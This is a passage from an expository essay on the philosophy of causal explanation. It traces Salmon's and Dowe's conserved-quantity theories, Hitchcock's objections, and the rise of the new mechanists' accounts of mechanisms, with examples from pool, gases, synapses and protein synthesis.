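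Neither definition includes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. In the broken window example, suppose that a nitrogen molecule strikes the glass at the same moment as the baseball. Salmon identified the ball as the cause without using a counterfactual by comparing momenta. A ball of 0.145 kg travelling at 30 metres per second has a momentum of about 4.4 kg m/s, while a nitrogen molecule at 500 metres per second has about 2 × 10⁻²³ kg m/s. The pieces of glass fly off with far more momentum than the molecule had, so it must have come from the ball. This comparison identifies the right collision, but it assumes that momentum is the relevant quantity.

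Salmon accepted Dowe's definition of an interaction but revised his definition of a process, mostly to exclude shadows. He first asked whether the quantity in that definition should be *invariant*, meaning that it has the same value for all observers, however they are moving. Momentum is conserved, but it is not invariant, because a train's momentum is zero for its passengers and large for someone on the platform. An electron's charge is both conserved and invariant. Salmon preferred invariant quantities because observers in relative motion agree about which events are causally connected.

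However, pseudo-processes have invariant features too. If someone switches on a light for a moment and a moving cat casts a shadow, the space-time interval between the beginning and end of the shadow is the same for every observer. Salmon therefore required a process to have its quantity at each moment, which excludes the interval, because the interval belongs only to the shadow's whole history. He also required the amount to be more than zero, so that nobody could say that a shadow carries a charge of zero. With one more change, he arrived at these definitions in 1994:

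- A causal process is the world-line of an object that, at every moment of its history, *transmits* some non-zero amount of an invariant quantity.
- A process transmits a quantity from A to B if it has the quantity at A, at B and at every stage in between, and if no interaction after A, up to and including B, involves an exchange of that quantity.

The definition of transmission is the old at-at theory with a quantity in place of a mark. In 1997 Salmon revised it to use conserved quantities again and to require that the amount stay fixed. He also changed "from A to B" to "between A and B" to avoid building a direction of time into the definition.

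Salmon and Dowe also disagreed about which quantities count as conserved. Dowe meant those that are conserved according to current theories. But physicists regarded parity, a quantity connected with mirror symmetry, as conserved until work by T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang in 1956 led them to give this up for one class of interactions. On Dowe's wording, whether something is a causal process could therefore depend on which theories are current. Salmon replied that theories give us good reason to regard a quantity as conserved, but whether it is conserved is a fact about the world. He added that the quantity only has to remain constant, whether or not this is a law, so he did not need to solve Hempel's problem of distinguishing laws from accidental generalizations.

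Taken literally, Salmon's definition makes most processes very short. A gas molecule typically travels about a ten-millionth of a metre before it hits another and exchanges momentum, which ends one process and begins another. A bullet in flight is strictly a long series of processes, since air molecules keep striking it. Salmon was content to treat the bullet as a single process when the exchanges are too small to matter. Dowe thought a theory of causal processes should apply to bullets and baseballs directly, so he did not require the amount of a conserved quantity to stay constant.

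### Possessing a quantity and transmitting it

Salmon and Dowe still disagreed about the word "transmits". Dowe thought that an object only has to possess a conserved quantity, and that Salmon's definition of transmission was unnecessary. They argued over Salmon's old example of the spot of light that a rotating lamp throws on a wall. Energy is present at every point along the spot's path. Salmon concluded that possession is not enough, because the lamp supplies this energy afresh at each point and the spot does not carry it from place to place.

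Dowe replied that the spot of light has a size, a shape and a speed, but no energy, because the energy belongs to the wall. Salmon then proposed an object made up of each patch of wall for only as long as the light falls on it. This object has energy throughout its history. In *Causality and conserved quantities* (1995), Dowe defended his view that possessing a conserved quantity is sufficient, and he denied that such a collection of patches is an object. He compared it to a supposed object that is the coin in his pocket for a while, then the red pen on his desk, and then his watch. He argued that a genuine object must be wholly present whenever it exists.

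Salmon was not persuaded. The coin, the pen and the watch are in different places, but the lit patches form a continuous path, and he could not see why the patch lit at a given moment is not wholly present at that moment. To exclude the series of patches, Dowe needed a notion of what makes something the same object over time, which he left unanalysed and which is hard to analyse. A boat can survive the replacement of every plank, so being made of the same matter cannot be the test. When two identical quantum particles collide, no one can determine, even in principle, which outgoing particle is which incoming one.

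Salmon's definition excludes the lit patches more simply, since they keep absorbing energy from the light and so do not transmit energy. But this works only because the energy comes from outside. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, described a case without an outside supply. A shadow of constant area moves across a metal plate with an even electric charge on its surface. The shaded area always contains the same amount of charge, and nothing has to replenish it. By Salmon's 1994 definitions, the shadow transmits charge and is therefore a causal process.

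Salmon agreed with Dowe that the charge belongs to the plate and not to the shadow. He still had to deal with the moving area of plate that lies in shadow at each moment. He pointed out that when two things with a conserved quantity meet, their amounts add up. If the moving area brought its own charge, the charge density would rise wherever it arrived and fall again when it left. The density stays the same, so only the plate transmits charge. This is a good answer to Hitchcock's case, but it depends on deciding which objects have their own charge. Salmon therefore needed some account of objects, though he had criticised Dowe for relying on an unexplained notion of an object.

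Hitchcock also worried that both versions may be circular. Charge stays constant only in a closed system, and a closed system seems to be one that has no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, the theory defines causal interactions in terms of conserved quantities, which it must in turn define in terms of causal interactions. Defining a closed system as one whose boundary nothing crosses does not solve the problem, because shadows cross boundaries without changing the total charge, and to exclude them we would already need to know which processes are causal.

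Hitchcock did not think any of this made causal processes suspect. He thought Kitcher had overstated his case, because a distinction can be real even if nobody has defined it perfectly, and he recommended using marks and conserved quantities together as guides to recognising causal processes. Froeyman is less generous in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, where he argues that neither theory offers a new account of what causation is. In his view, the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory, and the conserved quantity theory reduces to David Fair's 1979 physical theory, which explained causation as the transmission of energy.

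### Momentum and chalk

Hitchcock's main objection would stand even if the definitions were perfect. A pool player chalks her cue with blue chalk and strikes the cue ball, leaving a blue spot on it. The cue ball hits the eight ball, which rolls into the corner pocket. To put figures on the example, suppose that the cue ball has a mass of 0.17 kg and a speed of 2 metres per second. Its momentum is then

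0.17 kg × 2 m/s = 0.34 kg m/s.

If the eight ball has the same mass, the collision is head-on and the balls lose no energy, the cue ball stops dead and the eight ball rolls off at 2 metres per second with all 0.34 kg m/s of the cue ball's momentum. A cue ball without the blue spot would have had the same effect. A cue ball moving at half the speed would have given the eight ball only 0.17 kg m/s, and the eight ball might have stopped short of the pocket. So the momentum, unlike the blue spot, helps to explain the shot.

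Under the 1984 theory, the chalk spot and the momentum are equally good marks. The cue gave the ball both, the ball kept both until the collision, and either one shows that the moving ball is a causal process. Salmon would explain the shot by placing it in the network of causes: the cue meets the cue ball, the cue ball travels, it meets the eight ball, and the eight ball travels. This description is correct, but it does not distinguish the momentum from the chalk. Hitchcock made the general point that explanatory relevance holds between properties, whereas Salmon's network connects places and times.

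Blueness is not a conserved quantity, but requiring a process to transmit one still does not pick out the quantity that matters to where the eight ball ends up. The cue ball counts as a causal process if it transmits any conserved quantity. Of those that Hitchcock lists, only linear momentum matters to the eight ball's final position, but the speck of chalk has mass, and the cue ball also transmits electric charge and angular momentum.

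A defender could answer that we should look for the quantity the balls exchange when they collide, since we can describe the eight ball's motion by its momentum. Salmon suggested something like this in 1994, when he claimed that his definition of transmission helps to separate relevant interactions from irrelevant ones. The answer is reasonable for pool, but it fails for outcomes that are not amounts of a conserved quantity, which include most of what biologists and doctors want to explain.

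For example, when John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills, they dissolve and their ingredients enter his blood. These are causal processes and interactions by any of the definitions. Much the same happens when a woman takes the pills, yet they explain why she is not pregnant and not why he isn't. No conserved quantity corresponds to pregnancy, so tracing one cannot settle the matter. The example of the salt under a spell raises the same problem if the magician touches the salt with a wand, because the touch is also a causal interaction. Salmon had used both examples against Hempel, but they are also problems for Salmon's own account.

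### Salmon's concession

Salmon accepted the criticism in 1997. He compared his network of processes to a map of telephone lines, which shows who can talk to whom but not what they say. He now thought that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and connecting processes. He had said for years that statistical relevance is not enough without processes, and he admitted that he had virtually neglected the converse.

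An example from Ellis Crasnow shows why Salmon still wanted processes. A businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On days when she takes the seven o'clock bus, she finds a colleague from another site and freshly brewed coffee. Taking the early bus is statistically relevant to both, as a common cause would be. But no process runs from her boarding the bus to the coffee, which someone brewed before she arrived. The real common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before. In the Jones example, the processes are present, but the pills are excluded because they are statistically irrelevant.

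The concession also gave Salmon a way to accept some counterfactuals. If, in given circumstances, windows never break unless a ball hits them, we can say that a window broken by a ball would not have broken otherwise. He regarded this as a limiting case of statistical relevance, which we can support with observed frequencies and controlled experiments. He still rejected counterfactuals that rest on intuitions about which possible worlds are most like ours.

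Whether the combination is enough is doubtful. As the barometer showed, different causal claims can fit the same statistics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees no reason to think that adding processes will always decide between them. The pool table shows how they can fail to. Suppose that the player chalks her cue before every hard shot and never before a soft one. Balls with a blue spot then sink the eight ball more often than balls without one, and no record of her games can separate the effect of the chalk from that of the speed. Nor do the processes help, because the same ball carries both. (Some causes, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant, seem to involve no connecting process at all.)

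A billiards player could find out whether chalk or speed matters by chalking her cue before a soft shot. Salmon would have welcomed the experiment, but he would have had to explain why its results reveal what matters when the record of ordinary games does not. The natural answer is that the experiment changes the chalk while keeping the speed the same. Hitchcock suggested a similar answer when he praised Woodward's early work, which required an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. He also thought that theories based on probability and theories based on processes might be combined successfully, though he offered this only as a research programme.

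### The gas that nobody traces

In a gas, almost everything the individual processes do is irrelevant in the way the chalk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a mole of gas that expands at constant temperature into a larger container. Suppose the volume doubles, so the pressure falls from 100,000 to 50,000 pascals. Nobody can follow all 6 × 10²³ molecules, but Salmon could treat this as a practical limit. In 1997 he accepted a statistical treatment of the air molecules that bend the flight of a spinning baseball, without a description of each collision.

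Even if somebody could follow every molecule, the resulting account would show only how these particular paths led to a pressure of 50,000 pascals. It would leave out that very different paths could have produced the same pressure. Woodward had made the general point in 1989. Explanations in statistical mechanics often show that a great many starting conditions would have led to a similar outcome, so the actual outcome no longer seems a fluke. Even a complete account of the actual causal history does not contain this information.

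Statistical mechanics supports the stronger claim that nearly all possible arrangements give almost the same result. Suppose that each of N molecules is equally likely to be in the left or the right half of the container, independently of the others. The number in the left half will typically differ from N/2 by a fraction of about 1/√N. That fraction is 10 per cent for a hundred molecules, but for 6 × 10²³ it is roughly one part in a million million, far too little for a pressure gauge to register.

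The new mechanists later emphasized Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation, which separates two questions about the gas. If someone asks why the pressure fell this afternoon, the etiological answer is that a technician opened a valve and the gas spread into a second container. This answer does not mention molecules. Pool shots also call for etiological explanation because, as Hitchcock remarked, the microscopic structure of the eight ball does not show why it is in the pocket.

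Someone else may ask the constitutive question of what gives the gas this pressure at this volume and temperature. In its simplest form the answer goes as follows, for a cubic container with sides of length L:

1. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed u and rebounds at the same speed changes its momentum by 2mu.
2. It crosses the container and returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/u.
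3. It therefore exerts an average force on the wall of 2mu ÷ (2L/u) = mu²/L.
4. Adding the forces from N molecules moving in all directions and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ the average of the molecules' squared speeds.

At a constant temperature, the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩ stays the same, so doubling the volume halves the pressure. No molecule's path appears in the final equation, and many different sets of paths therefore give the same pressure. The derivation shows that the average squared speed matters and the individual paths do not. The distinction between the two questions does not show this by itself, because a complete list of 6 × 10²³ paths would also count as constitutive in Salmon's sense.

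## Mechanisms as organised systems, 1993 to 2005

An average over the molecules of a gas is enough to explain its pressure, because the pressure would stay the same if the molecules swapped places. An explanation of the heartbeat also has to describe where the valves and chambers are and in what order they act, because the heart would stop pumping blood if they swapped places. Salmon had made room for constitutive explanation without saying much about this kind of organisation. The philosophers studying biology who took up the subject in the 1990s became the new mechanists.

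The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces nearly all of the new mechanists to two universities. At Chicago, a programme in the conceptual foundations of science included Lindley Darden, William Bechtel, Robert Richardson and, later, Stuart Glennan. At Pittsburgh, Salmon taught Carl Craver. The groups overlapped. Peter Machamer, who wrote one of the movement's most cited papers with Darden and Craver, trained at Chicago before he moved to Pittsburgh.

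The Chicago philosophers drew on ideas older than Salmon's work on causal processes, so the new mechanism was more than his theory applied to biology. In 1971 the biologist Stuart Kauffman described "articulation of parts" explanations, in which one first specifies what a system does and then divides it into parts accordingly. Someone asking how the heart pumps blood will look at the muscle, while someone asking why it makes two sounds will look at the valves snapping shut. Kauffman's point that every mechanism is a mechanism *of* some phenomenon became widely accepted among the new mechanists. William Wimsatt, a philosopher at Chicago, wrote in 1972 that most biologists see their work as explaining types of phenomena by discovering mechanisms. Both men built on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, economies and human problem-solving.

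### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex things consist of parts that have parts of their own. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each contain about 1,000 pieces. Tempus adds one piece at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the telephone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on.

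If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece, Tempus completes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Hora completes a sub-assembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, but he needs 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

A teaching note from MIT reports that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found a fault in this calculation, though the answer is off by a factor of only two. If each step fails with probability p, the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of n pieces is

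[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p

This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 111 × 10.6, or roughly 1,170, for Hora, a ratio of nearly 2,000. Simon had counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, but five is the average number lost when the telephone interrupts him. Nine in ten of his attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten steps.

Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. He thought nature is full of hierarchies because they are the complex forms that "have the time to evolve".

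He then asked how such systems behave once they exist. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if it meets two conditions:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two equal cubicles, at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and 26 and 32 in the other. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room are at about 15 degrees and both in the second at about 29. After several days, the whole building is at about 22. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

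Molecules behave in a similar way. The covalent bonds that hold atoms together in a molecule typically take 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, while the hydrogen bonds between molecules take about 10. Molecules therefore stay intact when they separate from their neighbours. This pattern explains why scientists can treat something as complicated as a cell as a simple unit, because for many purposes only a few overall effects of what happens inside it matter outside. It also gives biologists reason to expect that they can learn something about an organism by studying its parts separately.

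### Taking a system apart

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) turned this expectation into an account of scientific discovery. Few philosophers at the time thought the search for mechanisms was central to biology. Bechtel and Richardson found that Hempel's model did not fit their cases from the life sciences at all. They described two strategies that researchers use instead. *Decomposition* divides a system's activity into simpler operations or the system into parts, and *localisation* assigns operations to parts.

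In their 2005 paper *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrated both strategies with cellular respiration, by which cells get energy from food. Biochemists decomposed the process *functionally*, into a series of chemical reactions. Cell biologists, who decomposed the cell *structurally*, used electron microscopes to find that mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell, have an inner membrane with many folds. They later found that small knobs on the folds contain an enzyme. By combining these results, researchers localised each stage of respiration. The early breakdown of glucose occurs in the fluid of the cell, a cycle of further reactions occurs in the interior of the mitochondrion, and the final stage, which yields most of the energy, occurs in the folds of its inner membrane.

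The aim of dividing a system is to find what Craver called *working parts*, which perform operations that help to explain what the system does. One could dice a cell into tiny cubes, but no cube would perform an operation that helps to explain respiration.

When researchers cannot match a part with an operation, they may doubt that the part exists. Cell biologists long suspected that the Golgi apparatus they saw in stained cells was a product of the staining. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued that it was, and they produced similar-looking structures from materials much like those in the stains. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell packs them for export, and serious doubts about the structure ended once its function was known.

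Localisation can also fail because researchers expect too much of a single part. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast cells could ferment sugar without living cells, and he attributed this to one substance, zymase. Biochemists eventually found that fermentation involves a dozen reactions and as many enzymes. The chapter titles of *Discovering Complexity* suggest several responses to such failures. Researchers can move from "direct" to "complex" localisation, dividing a task among several parts, or look for an integrated mechanism in which the parts affect one another. They can "reconstitute" the phenomenon, changing their view of what there is to explain, or reject the search for a mechanism altogether.

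In some networks, such as those in which many genes switch one another on and off, the behaviour depends so heavily on the connections that no part has a task of its own. Such a network is not "nearly decomposable", and studying its parts separately reveals little about it. Whether this often happens in biochemistry is disputed. The doctoral thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines the challenge that biochemical pathways lack the modular structure that decomposition assumes. Bechtel and Richardson presented decomposition and localisation as heuristics, so such a failure does not refute them. It does mean that the success of mechanistic research depends on a contingent fact about nature, much as Kitcher's unification seemed to depend on the world's not being a mess.

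### What came from Salmon

None of this required Salmon's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers connected it with his work only after Bechtel and Richardson's book. Salmon offered a general view of explanation that did not require laws or arguments. This view was attractive for biology, which seemed to have few universal laws. Andersen observes in *A field guide to mechanisms* that a follower of Hempel had to conclude either that biologists do not really explain anything or that Hempel's model applies mainly to physics.

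The new mechanists agreed with Salmon that one explains a phenomenon by showing what is responsible for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes causal explanation almost in his words, as showing how something "is situated in the causal structure of the world". But the new mechanists differed in what they took from the details of his theory.

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, called their approach compatible "in some ways" with Salmon's and kept his idea that causes produce their effects. They also thought statistical relevance useful for describing how the properties of things at one time bear on their properties later. They allowed that exchanges of conserved quantities might be all there is to some interactions in fundamental physics. But neurobiologists who study how a channel in a cell membrane opens want to know how it turns and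 bends, and Salmon's theory does not cover this. (Whether "activities" such as turning and bending add anything to a theory of causation became a dispute of its own.)

Bechtel and Abrahamsen credited Salmon with the insight that mechanisms are real systems in nature, so philosophers can explain by mechanisms without first settling what laws are. But they remarked that he was more concerned with causal explanation than with mechanisms in their sense. Glennan also wanted a causal-mechanical theory, but he replaced Salmon's basic unit, the continuous process, with the system. Craver adopted Salmon's distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation and concentrated on constitutive explanation. All of them stopped treating physics as the model science.

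Salmon only partly inspired the new mechanism. He gave its proponents a reason to regard a description of a mechanism as an explanation in its own right, and he taught one of the leading figures among them. But their concept of a mechanism as an organised system that can be taken apart came from Simon, Kauffman and Wimsatt.

### Four definitions

Glennan (1996) was probably the first of the group to define a mechanism. In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, he described it as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws". He wanted the parts to be robust enough to be removed, in principle, and studied elsewhere. By this standard a heart valve is clearly a part, but a molecule that exists only for an instant during a reaction may not be.

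Machamer and colleagues objected to defining mechanisms in terms of laws. No law describes how proteins bind to particular regions of DNA, though Ohm's law describes some of what happens when a nerve cell transmits a signal. On their definition, a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes" between set-up conditions and termination conditions. Entities are things, such as molecules and cells, and activities are what they do, such as binding and diffusing.

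In 2002 Glennan replaced laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations", an idea he took from Woodward. In a toilet cistern, for example, rising water lifts a float, and a lever attached to the float closes the inlet valve. The valve also closes if someone lifts the float by hand. The generalisation that links float and valve is invariant because it still holds under such interventions. It need not be a law of nature, and it stops being true if the lever snaps.

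Bechtel and Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how these are organised. The mechanism's "orchestrated functioning" is responsible for one or more phenomena.

| | Glennan (1996) | Machamer and colleagues | Glennan (2002) | Bechtel and Abrahamsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Robust parts of a complex system | Entities with suitable properties | Parts of a complex system | Component parts of a structure |
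| What the parts do | Interact according to direct causal laws | Engage in activities | Interact in ways that invariant generalisations describe | Perform operations |
| Organisation | Implied by "complex system" | Explicit: position and structure, order and timing | Implied by "complex system" | Explicit, often with feedback and several levels |
| Regularity | Comes from the laws | Explicit in the definition | Comes from the invariant generalisations | Not mentioned |

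Some of these differences are only verbal. Kaiser notes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that Bechtel attached no metaphysical claim to the word "operation". But Glennan originally held that an interaction is just a change in one part's properties that brings about a change in another's, while Machamer and colleagues insisted that activities, like entities, are a basic part of the world. Glennan later adopted their vocabulary without accepting that entities and activities are distinct kinds of thing.

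Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that defining mechanisms by a start and a finish encourages people to think of them as linear. A beating heart, for example, has no natural first stage. In cells, a later stage can control an earlier one. Near the end of the breakdown of glucose, an enzyme helps to make pyruvate, which the cell turns into acetyl-CoA. If the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than it can use, the surplus inhibits the enzyme. Machamer and colleagues had allowed for forks, joins and cycles, so the criticism applies only to the emphasis of their wording. As they also said, the finish is often a matter of choice. Scientists pick an endpoint because it is what they want to understand or because it completes what they regard as a single process.

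### How a signal crosses a synapse

Machamer and colleagues took their main example from nerve cells. Where two nerve cells meet, at a synapse, there is usually a gap of about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) between them. An electrical signal in the first cell makes it release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and changes the voltage of the second cell. The whole mechanism, with some steps filled in from standard textbooks, runs as follows.

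| Stage | Entities | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up conditions | First cell at rest, with closed channels in its membrane and packets (vesicles) of neurotransmitter inside; second cell close by, with receptors | An electrical signal spreads towards the end of the first cell |
| 1 | Sodium channels, sodium ions | Channels open; ions flow in and raise the voltage |
| 2 | Calcium channels, calcium ions | Channels open; ions flow in |
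| 3 | Vesicles, cell membrane | Vesicles fuse with the membrane and release neurotransmitter |
| 4 | Neurotransmitter molecules | Molecules diffuse across the gap |
| 5 | Neurotransmitter molecules, receptors | Molecules bind to receptors; ions flow into the second cell |
| Termination condition | Second cell | Its voltage has risen |

Each stage is itself a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues worked out the sodium channel in detail, using a textbook account of 1992. At rest the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, and there is more sodium outside than inside. The channel is a protein with two important features. One is a corkscrew-shaped section, the voltage gate, which carries evenly spaced positive charges. The other is a hairpin turn, the pore lining, which has its own arrangement of charges. These are set-up conditions, as are the temperature and acidity.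 On the textbook account, four things then happen:

1. The approaching signal makes the inside of the membrane less negative, which repels the positive charges on the voltage gate.
2. The gate rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends and moves the hairpin turn into the pore, where its charges let sodium through in preference to other ions.
4. Sodium ions move into the cell, driven by diffusion and electrical attraction.

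In the termination condition, the cell contains more sodium and its voltage has risen to a peak of about +50 millivolts. Machamer and colleagues preferred not to call this an "output", because nothing comes out. They also avoided "input", because the shape of the channel and its place in the membrane are part of the mechanism and do not enter it from outside.

The arrows in such an account have to stand for activities. If we knew only that the signal arrives and that sodium then enters, we would know a regularity but not how the first event produces the second. Repelling, rotating and opening supply the missing steps and give the mechanism what Machamer and colleagues called *productive continuity*. This resembles Salmon's requirement of a continuous process from cause to effect, but no single object or quantity has to travel the whole way. The sodium ions stay in the first cell, and the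 neurotransmitter only crosses the gap between the cells.

Organisation matters at every stage. A small molecule takes roughly a microsecond to diffuse across the 20-nanometre gap at a synapse. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so crossing a gap a thousand times wider would take about a second. The same entities could still engage in the same activities, but the synapse would be far too slow to control a muscle.

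Machamer and colleagues also said that an explanation stops, or *bottoms out*, at entities and activities that a field regards as unproblematic, and that these change as the field develops. Neurobiologists, for example, rarely ask how quantum mechanics accounts for the forces between the charges. Salmon's ideal, the complete causal structure of a region of space and time, had no such stopping point.

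Bechtel and Abrahamsen argued that people get from a list of parts and activities to the phenomenon by mentally simulating the mechanism, often with the help of a diagram, rather than by deduction. They cited experiments in which the psychologist Mary Hegarty gave people problems about simple pulley systems and measured their reaction times and eye movements. Although the pulleys all move at once, her subjects worked out the motions one pulley at a time, and they found it harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. Mental simulation fails for mechanisms with many interacting parts, so scientists turn to scale models, equations and computer simulations. A defender of Hempel could reply that solving equations is a kind of deduction, but the equations help only if they describe how the parts actually work, which the DN model does not require.

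### Schemas and sketches

Scientists usually want to explain a type of mechanism and not one particular synapse. Machamer and colleagues called an abstract description of a type a *mechanism schema* if scientists know how to fill in its parts and activities. Their example is the pattern by which cells make proteins:

DNA → RNA → protein

Biologists can fill in the schema DNA → RNA → protein with a particular stretch of DNA and predict the order of the amino acids that make up the protein. The schema holds for most proteins in most species. Some viruses follow RNA → protein, and retroviruses follow RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These schemas are just as abstract but apply to fewer cases.

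A *mechanism sketch* has gaps that nobody can yet fill. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis. It showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell the amino acids join together, but it had no step that puts them in the right order. According to a letter he wrote in 1999, he and his colleagues already knew that DNA had to play some role.

James Watson started from the other end of the problem. In a 1954 diagram, he supposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes, an idea adapted from the physicist George Gamow. Each kind of amino acid would fit into its own kind of hole, so the order of the holes would determine the order of the amino acids. This supplied the missing activity, fitting, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the bodies where proteins form. By 1958 biologists knew that DNA differs greatly between species while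 ribosomal RNA is very similar, so similar holes would have had to produce quite different proteins.

The solution combined ideas from both fields. A separate molecule, messenger RNA, carries a copy of the DNA sequence to the ribosome. Small transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and line up in the right order because their bases form hydrogen bonds with the messenger's. Francis Crick had predicted something like the transfer RNAs by reasoning from the activity to the entity. Nucleic acids are well suited to forming hydrogen bonds but not to binding amino acids directly, so he inferred that the cell must contain adaptors.

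A schema looks much like one of Kitcher's argument patterns, since both are templates that scientists fill in differently for different cases. But in Kitcher's pattern for Mendelian genetics, the later lines follow logically from the earlier ones, whereas the arrow from DNA to RNA in a schema stands for something that happens in a cell.

### Glennan's case against the network

In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation* (2002), Glennan argued that the faults of Salmon's theory came from his concept of a mechanism. Salmon's mechanisms are networks of processes and interactions that lead up to a particular event, whereas Glennan's are systems with a stable arrangement of parts that can behave in the same way repeatedly.

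Treating a mechanism as an organised system makes it easier to explain regularities. The causal network that leads to one flush of a toilet, with all its moving water molecules, will never occur again. The float, lever and valve remain from one flush to the next, and they explain why the cistern stops filling every time. There is no need to trace the molecules, because the parts of the system are the float, lever and valve.

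Glennan also thought his approach could answer Hitchcock's objection about the chalk on the cue ball. In Salmon's network, the chalk and the momentum travel along the same line. On Glennan's definition, invariant generalisations describe how a mechanism's parts interact. Changing the cue ball's momentum changes the motion of the eight ball, but adding chalk does not, so the relevant generalisation includes only momentum.

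This is a good answer, but it does not depend on treating mechanisms as systems. The generalisations specify which properties matter, and Salmon could have added them to his network. The idea of a system contributes a stable thing to generalise about. As Glennan pointed out, it also allows a kind of unification, because many different systems can work by the same kind of mechanism. A unificationist would welcome this but would still ask whether the mechanism explains because it is common or would explain just as well if only one system worked that way.

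### Mechanisms that usually fail

In 2000 Machamer and colleagues required a mechanism to work in the same way, "always or for the most part", under the same conditions. Their own example, neurotransmission, does not always meet this standard. At many synapses in the brain, most arriving signals release no neurotransmitter. Even if only one signal in five causes a release, the opening of the channels and the fusing of a vesicle explain that release as fully as they would at a more reliable synapse.

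Salmon had made the same point against Hempel using the example of paresis, which only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. Requiring mechanisms to work for the most part brings back Hempel's requirement of high probability, this time as a condition on the mechanism that explains. It also fits badly with the rest of what Machamer and colleagues wrote, since they held that activities explain, not the regularities that activities sustain. Machamer gave up the requirement in 2004.

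Other philosophers wanted to include mechanisms that operate only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one reason why the minimal definition that many now accept does not mention regularity. On this definition, a mechanism consists of entities whose organised activities are responsible for a phenomenon. The definition also drops Bechtel and Abrahamsen's requirement that a mechanism perform a function, so a mechanism need not serve any purpose.

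One reason to keep some regularity is that a biologist testing a proposed mechanism has to make it run many times, changing one part and then another. Andersen connects the regularity of mechanisms with this experimental practice. She distinguishes this sense of "mechanism" from a broader, more metaphysical one that includes any unique causal chain. A ball that flies from a bat to a window and breaks it is a mechanism only in the broader sense. Glennan later argued for including such one-off mechanisms, although they have no stable arrangement of parts and are hard to tell apart from the networks he had criticised Salmon for in 2002.

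## What causation is inside a mechanism, 1996 to the present

A cistern stops filling because the rising water lifts the float and the float closes the valve. "Lifts" and "closes" are causal terms. Every definition of a mechanism also contains a causal term, such as "interact", "produce" or "responsible for". So one can agree that scientists explain things by mechanisms and still ask what it is for one part to cause a change in another.

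In his last account, Salmon held that the parts of a mechanism interact causally by exchanging a conserved quantity such as momentum. Few new mechanists kept this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found that it is of little use outside fundamental physics and doesn't account well for causes that consist in the absence or removal of something. Philosophers who sought a different account disagree about whether a cause must produce its effect through a connecting process or only make a difference to it.

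### Activities as kinds of causing

Machamer and colleagues thought the word "cause" means little until we replace it with a more specific verb. They took this idea from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose examples include scraping, pushing, carrying and burning. Pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does to the bacteria, not because of penicillin as such, and a biologist can describe that activity. Activities differ in speed, duration, the energy they need and the distance over which they work, and scientists discover which kinds there are.

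Machamer and James Bogen later argued that activities let us understand production without counterfactuals. Whether a signal opened a channel in a nerve cell is a fact about what happened on that occasion, and Bogen saw no reason why it should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Both relied on Anscombe's argument that a cause can produce an effect even if causes of that kind do not regularly produce such effects. This suits unreliable mechanisms, such as a synapse that releases neurotransmitter after only one signal in five.

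In *Mechanisms*, Glennan (2010) agreed that production is a fact about the particular case, but objected that nobody had explained what production is. Calling activities "producers of change", or saying that effects "derive from" their causes, only gives synonyms for "cause". Defenders reply that we learn what causing is from pushing, bending and hitting, and need no general definition. Glennan accepted this as an account of how we learn, but thought that if the word "cause" means anything, a theory should identify something general about causation.

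Without a general account, it is also hard in practice to tell which verbs stand for activities. "Pushes" clearly does, unlike "is correlated with". But biologists constantly use verbs such as "inhibits", "permits" and "releases", and a list of typical activities like pushing and pulling does not settle whether these are ways of producing something.

### Glennan's mechanical theory

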